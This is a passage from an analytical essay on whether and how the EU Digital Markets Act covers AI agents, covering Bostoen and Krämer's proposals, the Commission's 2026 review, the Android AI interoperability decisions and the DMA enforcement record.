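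An agent also needs information about its user, such as whether they hate early flights, to book a trip well. After several years it may have a great deal of this information, which a competing agent would have to gather from scratch, so switching becomes harder even if the competitor is just as good. Learning from millions of users is a different advantage, which favours the largest provider, though Bostoen and Krämer note that the benefit of extra data probably shrinks once a company has a lot of it. Several large providers could therefore end up with similarly good agents and still find it hard to win each other's users.

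### The search for a category

The DMA can address much of the first risk without covering agents. The Commission has already designated Apple's iOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows, the operating systems most likely to keep competing agents out. An agent's own legal category matters more when the agent has become the gateway, because the Commission can designate it only if it fits one of the ten kinds of core platform service.

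Bostoen and Krämer assume that a service can fit only one category of core platform service. The Act refers to a core platform service in the singular, and counting users would become messy if a service belonged to two categories. They cite TikTok as a precedent. Its owner, ByteDance, wanted the Commission to treat it as a video-sharing service, but the Commission designated it as a social network. There were good arguments for both, yet neither side explored a double designation. ByteDance did not contest the category in court, so no judge had to decide the point. Bostoen and Krämer first call the single category a safe assumption, but in their conclusion they write that the Act "does not permit multiple designations", which is a stronger claim than the TikTok case supports.

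They quickly rule out social networks, video sharing, messaging and advertising. Online intermediation, the category for marketplaces and app stores, requires a contract between the service and the businesses that sell through it. An agent sent to buy a sweater normally has no contract with the shop. It visits the shop's website or goes through a marketplace that does have one. OpenAI made partnerships with DoorDash, Uber and others for its Operator agent, but an agent can work without such deals. Cloud computing doesn't fit either, because agents use computing power and do not offer it to others.

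Search engines are a closer match. The Act's definition covers a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Bostoen and Krämer give the example of asking an agent for the cheapest tickets to the next Shania Twain concert. The agent searches the web and comes back with a ticket, which is arguably a result. But agents also do things that require no search, and some use another company's search engine, as ChatGPT did with Microsoft's Bing, so it is unclear whether an agent is a search engine or just uses one. The same problem arises with web browsers, which the Act defines as software for accessing and interacting with web content. Early agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked largely through a browser, looking at the screen and clicking as a person would. Bostoen and Krämer think it more accurate to say that agents rely on search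 engines and browsers, although the distinction will blur if people stop using either one directly.

An operating system controls a device's basic functions and lets applications run on it. Today's agents are mostly applications. Apple Intelligence can use functions inside other apps, but those apps still run on iOS. If agents take over control of devices, they could count as operating systems, though Bostoen and Krämer do not expect that soon.

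### An old category for a new product

That leaves virtual assistants, which the Act defines as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions", whether spoken, written or gestured, and that on this basis gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that receives a request and books a flight clearly fits this definition. The legal test depends on what the software does, so it makes little difference that some companies distinguish assistants, which react to requests, from agents, which pursue a goal more independently.

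The provision's history is less helpful. The Commission's original proposal did not include virtual assistants. Lawmakers added them while the Commission was investigating connected household devices, with a focus on voice assistants. The text reflects this where it refers to controlling connected devices and where it defines an assistant's business users as developers who offer an app or function through it. Such apps and functions sound very much like the "skills" companies built for Alexa.

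In 2024 this history made Bostoen and Krämer hesitate. They thought adding agents to the Act would give more legal certainty, but pointed out that someone would then have to define an AI agent. In 2025 they gave the history less weight, because lawmakers had settled the Act's definition in closed negotiations and their reasons were not public. The definition was also much broader than it needed to be to cover Alexa, which suggested that lawmakers wanted to leave room for new technology.

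The 2025 reading is the better one. If lawmakers had wanted to cover only voice assistants, they could easily have said so, and they expressly included written requests. Bostoen and Krämer acknowledge that the reading has a limit. An agent that pursues a goal its user set last month is arguably still processing a demand, but the definition is much harder to apply to one that infers by itself that the user needs something and buys it.

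Foundation models fit none of the ten categories. If a company supplied a model to thousands of agents and then cut some of them off, the DMA would therefore not cover that conduct, although Article 102 could apply if the company was dominant. Bostoen and Krämer think the current coverage is enough while developers have several models to choose from. This is reasonable for the market they describe, but the gap would matter a great deal if developers lost that choice.

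### Counting businesses that never signed up

Even if an agent fits one of the Act's categories, its provider must still qualify as a gatekeeper. Monthly users are easy to count, but business users are harder because the definition of a business user dates from the era of Alexa. For example, a restaurant whose website an agent visits to book a table has not offered anything through the agent and may not know that the agent exists.

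Bostoen and Krämer address this problem by analogy with the rule for search engines. A search engine's business users are the businesses whose websites it indexes, even though they may have done nothing to be indexed. The restaurant would likewise count as a business user of the agent. They admit that this takes "a bit of a leap", and it is probably the weakest step in their argument. The rule for virtual assistants is in the same annex but is worded differently, and a company resisting designation would surely argue that the difference was deliberate.

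The Commission can amend the annex by a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing new legislation, and Bostoen and Krämer recommend doing so before any designation. Experience with cloud computing suggests their concern is justified. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), none of the big cloud providers notified their services in 2023, because they said they did not meet the thresholds. Some respondents to a later consultation blamed the definitions of business users and end users. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services anyway.

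Time is the other obstacle. Because of the Act's three-year threshold, a new product will normally escape designation at first. The Act offers two ways to move sooner:

- **Designation after a market investigation.** The Commission used this route in 2024 for Apple's iPadOS, which missed the thresholds. With an agent, it would still have to show that the provider was already entrenched, which Bostoen and Krämer call "a tall order" in a new and contested market.
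- **Designation as an emerging gatekeeper.** The Commission can act if a company will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future, but it can then impose only some of the duties. As of April 2026 it had never used this power.

Bostoen and Krämer saw no immediate need for either. They also want the Commission to consider the arguments of a company that passes the thresholds but can show that users and businesses could easily do without its agent. The Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards.

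### Interpret first, legislate later

The 2025 report proposes two steps. In the near to medium term, the Commission would amend the definition of business users and then designate any agent that qualified as a virtual assistant. Later, as agents became more autonomous, Parliament and the Council would change the definition of a virtual assistant or replace it with one written for agents. The new wording could cover software that anticipates users' "needs" as well as software that responds to requests.

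This order is appealing because nobody has to define a technology before knowing what it will become. Interpretation works immediately but leaves companies and investors less sure how the rules apply. New legislation gives more certainty but takes longer, since it requires a market investigation and a proposal to Parliament and the Council. It would also give elected lawmakers a say on AI, which hardly featured when they wrote the Act. Bostoen and Krämer thought lawmakers' involvement mattered while the United States was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules.

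The proposal is largely compatible with *Two Views*, even though Bostoen and van der Veer thought it premature to apply the DMA to generative AI. *Two Views* was mostly about whether the DMA should apply yet, while the report with Krämer is mostly about whether it can. The report is still fairly patient about timing, proposing to keep existing operating systems open now and to designate agents if they become important gateways. The two differ more in tone than in position. *Two Views* stressed how lively competition was, while Bostoen and Krämer end by predicting that today's gatekeepers will probably remain gatekeepers despite the DMA.

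### Other answers

Yasar and co-authors proposed giving generative AI its own category, as did a paper at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A new category could cover foundation models, which do not fit any reading of "virtual assistant". But it would require new legislation, and its definition would have to remain sensible for some years, which is difficult because AI products change quickly.

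A sceptic could also doubt that the Act covers agents at all, and the problem with business users partly supports that doubt. Bostoen and Krämer show that the Commission has a good argument for designation, but they don't show that it would certainly win in court.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, opposes designation. ICLE's *The DMA's AI Dilemma* contrasts competition law, which is slow but can adapt, with an Act that did not anticipate AI and "may age faster than expected". ICLE adds in a white paper that the rise of AI casts some doubt on the reason for having such rules. Bostoen and Krämer's study partly answers this kind of objection by finding that broad definitions have kept the Act usable. Yet they also recommend several amendments only three years after lawmakers adopted the Act, so ICLE has a point about ageing. Competition law, which ICLE prefers,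 is slow, as Google Shopping showed.

### The Commission's 2026 review

The Act required the European Commission to review it by May 2026. The Commission held a separate consultation on AI and sorted the replies into three groups. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules. A large number wanted changes, such as a new category for generative AI or a definition of search engines that expressly included AI services. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and organisations affiliated with them, urged caution, arguing that the sector was young and competitive.

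The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on 28 April, sided mainly with the first group, finding the Act fit for purpose and in no need of amendment for now. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) says the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. On AI, the Commission promised to assess further whether some services should be designated as virtual assistants. It also left open the possibility of updating the duties and investigating whether AI services need their own category.

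This is close to the first step that Bostoen and Krämer proposed. The Commission would be unlikely to study whether to designate AI services as virtual assistants if it thought the category covered only assistants like Alexa. But it has not adopted their reading in a decision, and in the review it did not announce the change to the definition of business users that they wanted first. It also rejected a suggestion to shorten the three-year period for fast-moving services such as AI. By the time of the review, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds. Perhaps none did, but a company has little reason to notify while it can argue about who counts as a business user.

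On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risks they create, among other duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, more than three times the DMA's threshold. Stan explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses.

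The decision imposes no duties under the DMA, but it bears on a question Bostoen and Krämer left open, whether an AI product is a search engine or only uses one. Both laws define a search engine by its ability to search, in principle, all websites. The Commission has now accepted that one function of a chatbot can meet that test while the rest of the product does not. If it took the same approach under the DMA, it could avoid the worst of the counting problem, because every business with an indexed website would count. However, it would then be regulating ChatGPT's searches, while an agent can also book, buy and pay.

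## What the Act would require of AI agents, and its enforcement so far

The duties that follow from designating an AI agent would depend on the category the Commission chooses. Bostoen and Krämer assess how each duty would affect competition between agents. Lawmakers wrote most of the duties with app stores, browsers or search engines in mind, but several also fit agents well. The most useful of these already apply to Apple, Google and Microsoft as owners of designated operating systems.

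### The main duties

Article 6(3) lets users uninstall any app on a gatekeeper's operating system unless it is essential, meaning that no other company could reasonably offer it as a separate product. This covers pre-installed AI agents, whoever made them. But phone makers are building AI so deeply into their systems that they may soon argue it is essential. Bostoen and Krämer say that even if this argument succeeded, phone makers would have to give competing agents equal access, though people may be reluctant to install a second agent when they can't remove the first.

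The same article requires gatekeepers to make it easy to change default settings that steer users to their own products. Sometimes they must also show a choice screen, which asks the user to pick from a list of competing services. A phone maker has to show one only if it is a gatekeeper for both the operating system and the default search engine, browser or virtual assistant. Apple offers iPhone users a choice of browsers because the Commission has designated Safari, but not a choice of search engines, because the default one belongs to Google.

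The evidence on choice screens is mixed. The European Commission's staff document for the 2026 review reports that new users of the Aloha browser rose by 250% and that Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. Both browsers are small on the iPhone, so even a doubling may barely change market shares. Bostoen and Krämer think choice screens could work better for agents than for browsers, because people have not yet settled on a familiar agent.

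Article 6(7), on interoperability, matters most for agents. A gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. It may restrict access to protect the device, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate.

Three other duties could help:

- **Ranking (Article 6(5)).** A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies.
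- **Data portability (Article 6(9)).** Users can take their data to another service, continuously and in real time.
- **Tying (Article 5(8)).** A gatekeeper may not make people sign up for one of its core platform services in order to use another. The second service must already be designated or meet the Act's user thresholds, so the ban does not stop a gatekeeper from using an established product to launch a new agent.

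### Buying the sweater

Suppose that the person who sees a sweater on a billboard has an Android phone and prefers an independent agent to Google's Gemini, and that the Commission has designated Android but not Gemini.

The independent agent first needs the camera to photograph the sweater. Under Article 6(7), its developer can demand the same access that Gemini has. If the user can start Gemini by speaking to the phone, the user must be able to start the agent that way too. The agent then has to order the sweater through a browser or a shopping app. Google must again let it do whatever Gemini can do, but this duty does not bind the shop, which may block agents altogether. Finally, the agent has to pay and check the calendar for a time when the user is home. If Gemini can reach the payment system and calendar through Android, the developer can ask for the same access.

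Equal access also limits what a competitor can demand. If Google does not let Gemini make payments without the user's confirmation, an independent developer cannot demand the ability to do so for its own agent, even if it has found a safe way to provide it.

The duty may not apply if a phone maker has no agent of its own and pre-installs another company's, perhaps for a share of the revenue. Bostoen and Krämer think a close partnership, such as Apple's with OpenAI, should still count as the phone maker's own service. A looser deal could fall outside the Act, which gives phone makers a reason to use another company's agent instead of building their own. Competition law would then have to deal with any exclusivity.

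Designating Gemini as a virtual assistant would add some rights, but fewer than one might expect.

| What the user or independent agent could get | Only Android designated | Gemini designated too |
|---|---|---|
| The same access as Gemini to the phone's features | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of Gemini | Yes, unless it is essential | Yes, unless it is essential |
| A different default agent | Through the settings | Through a choice screen as well |
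| Transfer of the user's history with Gemini | Only under general data protection law | Yes, continuously and in real time |
| Protection against having to sign up for Gemini to use another designated Google service | Only if Gemini meets the user thresholds | Yes |
| Anonymised data on what Gemini's users ask for | No | No, unless the Act changes |

The purchase would go much the same way with or without designation. Designation would matter more if the user wanted to leave Gemini after several years, because they could take their history to a competitor. Bostoen and Krämer want that history to include the agent's answers as well as the user's requests. They acknowledge the drawback that competitors could train their own models on those answers and catch up without the same investment. Users could not sensibly transfer what a model has learned about them through changes to its billions of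 parameters.

Portability has also worked less smoothly than the Act's wording suggests. Several gatekeepers have interpreted "continuous and real-time" access as a download that users can schedule once a day for a limited period. Still, about 40 outside companies had connected to the gatekeepers' transfer tools by the 2026 review. One of them, Fabric, lets people share their data with AI agents.

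A separate rule, Article 5(2), limits the data that Google can give its own agent. Without the user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services. According to the staff document, more than 45% of users refuse this consent at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some situations. Such refusals could noticeably weaken the advantage of a company that also runs a search engine, a map service and a video site. However, Bostoen and Krämer in principle prefer making companies share data to stopping them from using it, because restrictions also prevent improvements that come from learning from data.

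### When the agent picks the shop

Suppose Gemini has become the main way people shop and Google sends sweater orders to its own marketplace. If the Commission had designated Gemini as a virtual assistant, Google would have to let users change that default. The ban on self-preferencing would probably apply too. The Act's definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants and covers cases where the user sees only one result. Bostoen and Krämer therefore think the ban can apply to an agent that buys something without showing a list.

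Detecting a breach would be much harder, because the shopper has no list of results to check. The Act also requires ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory, but an agent's choice comes from a neural network that even its developer can explain only in general terms. Bostoen and Krämer doubt that such explanations could establish with enough legal certainty whether a choice was fair. A regulator could send an agent thousands of similar requests and count where the orders go, but good agents tailor their choices to each user, so the provider could attribute many differences to personalisation.

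The ban on self-preferencing also covers only the gatekeeper's own products. Only the vaguer requirement of fair ranking conditions could cover an agent that favours whichever shop pays the most. This limit is awkward because Bostoen and Krämer are especially worried about agents that are free to users and earn their money from businesses.

### Three proposed amendments

Bostoen and Krämer consider the existing duties sufficient for an agent that has itself become a gateway, provided the Commission designates it as a virtual assistant. Their proposed changes to the duties are meant to help new agents compete.

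The first concerns Article 6(11), which makes Google share with other search engines anonymised data about what people search for and click on. Bostoen and Krämer would extend the duty to virtual assistants, because agents improve with feedback from users. The two suggest interpreting "click and view data" more broadly, as data about what the user does next, because an agent's user may never click on anything.

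Anonymising this data would be difficult. Someone who asks an agent to deliver a sweater on Thursday after the school run reveals more than someone who types "wool sweater" into a search engine. Removing the identifying details may also remove much of what makes the data useful. Competitors have already complained that the search data Google offers leaves out most of what is relevant.

In July 2026 the Commission did part of what the amendment would do, without changing the Act. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced a binding decision that makes AI chatbots with a search function eligible for Google's search data from January 2027. The decision sets out how to anonymise and price the data, and lets Google check beforehand whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks. But the data still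 comes only from Google Search. If people take their questions to Gemini instead, the data will cover less of what they ask, and the case for the amendment will be stronger.

The second proposal would stop gatekeepers from forcing app developers to integrate with the gatekeepers' virtual assistants. Article 5(7) already bans forced use of a gatekeeper's payment services, identification services and browser engines, but does not mention assistants. A phone maker could therefore require every shopping app to work with its own agent, giving that agent an advantage over independent ones. Developers sometimes want to refuse. Meta, for example, which has its own assistant, kept some Apple Intelligence features out of its apps.

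Bostoen and Krämer more tentatively suggest a third change, which is to add cloud services to Article 6(12). That article requires app stores, search engines and social networks to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access terms. As the Act stands, even a designated cloud provider could offer a competing AI developer worse terms without breaching that article.

The Commission can update the Act's duties by delegated act, so these changes, unlike a new category for AI, may not need new legislation.

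### Opening Android and iOS

A second decision in the July 2026 announcement sets out how Google must open Android to competing AI services under Article 6(7). Users will be able to start their preferred assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and let it act inside apps, for example to book a taxi. This is very close to the sweater example. The measures cover 11 Android features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. About 60% of the EU's mobile users have an Android device.

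*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a Bruegel working paper, called the draft measures "substantive and well-targeted". It found they covered the main things an assistant needs from a phone: a way for the user to call it up, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act on the device, and access to AI models built into the system.

Google objects on security grounds. Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass protections built into the hardware. Google has a commercial reason to object, but the concern is real, because an agent that can see the screen, read messages and make payments can do a lot of damage if it is malicious or badly secured. Bostoen and Krämer expected security to be more contentious here than in the dispute over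 alternative browser engines on iPhones, because an agent needs more kinds of access and acts on its own.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* finds that the final decision gives Google somewhat more control than the April draft did, and that the Commission may be taking a more flexible view of what may be done to protect a device. How Google uses that control will largely determine whether independent agents get equal access in practice.

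The timing is less encouraging. The Commission finished the proceeding within six months of opening it in January 2026, but users will not benefit until July 2027, more than three years after Google became subject to the interoperability duty. An independent agent could lose most of its potential users in that time.

Apple has been through a similar process. In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions on how Apple must handle interoperability requests and open nine iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and headphones. Apple appealed against both but also began to comply, and by December 2025 it had opened several of the features, including easier pairing and better notifications.

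Request numbers give a rough idea of how the duty works without such a decision. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. Microsoft had released seven solutions. The figures don't show how reasonable the requests were, and Android was more open than iOS to begin with. Even so, they suggest that agent developers cannot rely on requests alone.

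### Cloud services and WhatsApp

The Commission's investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which it aimed to finish by November 2026, bear directly on the third proposed amendment. Designating either service would stop its provider from using business customers' private data to compete with them. This could protect an AI start-up that trains its model on a competitor's cloud, but designation would not guarantee fair access terms.

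A third investigation, scheduled to take 18 months, is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. It covers obstacles to using several clouds together, the bundling of services and one-sided contracts, and may lead to proposals for new rules. The Commission has therefore taken up the problem Bostoen and Krämer identified but has not endorsed their solution.

The WhatsApp case exposes a gap in the Act that they did not propose to close. In February 2026 the Commission notified Meta that it might impose interim measures to reverse Meta's exclusion of competing AI assistants from WhatsApp while the antitrust investigation continued. The Commission acted under competition law, even though WhatsApp is a designated messaging service under the Act. The Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with competing messaging services but not with AI assistants, and Article 6(7) covers only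 operating systems and virtual assistants.

Bostoen and Krämer had noted in a footnote that closed platforms such as messaging services would probably give competing agents no access. They nevertheless found no significant gaps in the Act's coverage of companies that shut agents out, because they treated the phone's operating system as the most likely obstacle. This conclusion was too optimistic, because people already spend much of their time in messaging apps and can use an assistant there without installing anything.

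The case partly supports ICLE's objection that the Act was designed for a different market. Bostoen and Krämer would probably reply that the duties often fit agents anyway, because lawmakers grouped virtual assistants with browsers and operating systems as software on which other services depend. They admit this fit is coincidental and some duties suit agents badly. For example, Article 6(10) gives businesses access to data about their customers on a platform, which makes little sense when the agent acts for the customer and deals with the business directly.

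This reply is convincing for phones, where the Android decision uses the existing duties much as Bostoen and Krämer suggested, but less so for messaging apps and for the models and chips that agents depend on. Bostoen and Krämer doubt that the Act alone can prevent long-term concentration in AI. They suggest that policymakers should aim more for temporary monopolies, in which a better product can replace the leader, than for many competitors at once.

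### Fines, speed and app store fees

Bostoen's earlier account of the Act stressed its "need for speed", so it is fair to judge the Act by its enforcement record. By April 2026 the Commission had opened six cases against gatekeepers for breaking the rules. Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report* gives the size of the first two fines, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports two more.

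| Company and issue | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Apple: browser choice and default settings | Closed in April 2025 after Apple made changes |
| Apple: limits on telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store | €500 million fine in April 2025; Apple appealed |
| Meta: making users accept data combination or pay | €200 million fine in April 2025; Meta appealed |
| Google: favouring its own services in search | €460 million fine in July 2026 |
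| Google: limits on telling customers about cheaper offers outside Google Play | €430 million fine in July 2026 |
| Apple: conditions for installing apps from outside the App Store | Preliminary finding of a breach in April 2025; still open in April 2026 |

The Google search case took 28 months, whereas the Commission took almost seven years to decide Google Shopping. The Act has clearly made decisions faster, but changing a company's behaviour is taking longer. The 2026 decision again found that Google favoured its own shopping service, nine years after the first fine for doing so. Bostoen and Krämer had already noted that Google came under investigation again despite its long experience with a similar remedy.

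In November 2025 Bostoen remarked that US antitrust had done more than the EU to lower app store fees. The European record at that point largely supports the remark. Article 5(4) lets developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and the app store may charge only for having first brought them the customer. But Apple was contesting its fine in court, and in April 2026 the Commission was still assessing Apple's and Google's revised terms.

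The comparison is slightly unfair to the Act, which is meant to lower ordinary commissions indirectly, by giving developers other ways to sell, rather than by capping them. It has made some progress. Several competing app stores now operate on iPhones, which Apple did not allow before. In July 2026 the Commission also found that Google's fees on sales outside Google Play were too high and lasted too long, but its announcement gave no figure for a lawful fee.

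Respondents to the 2026 review also complained that enforcement was too slow or too weak. Some asked for binding deadlines, which the Commission considered unnecessary. The European Parliament was increasingly pressing for much stronger enforcement at the time, according to Table.Media's *DMA review* (2026).

The Commission prefers to settle what it can through talks with gatekeepers. In such talks, it persuaded Microsoft to let users assign the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to another company's AI. After the July fines, it continued talks with Google about applying the ban on self-preferencing to AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries in Google's search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search). Both can answer a question without the usual page of links, so the Commission has to deal with hidden choices even before agents do much of the shopping.
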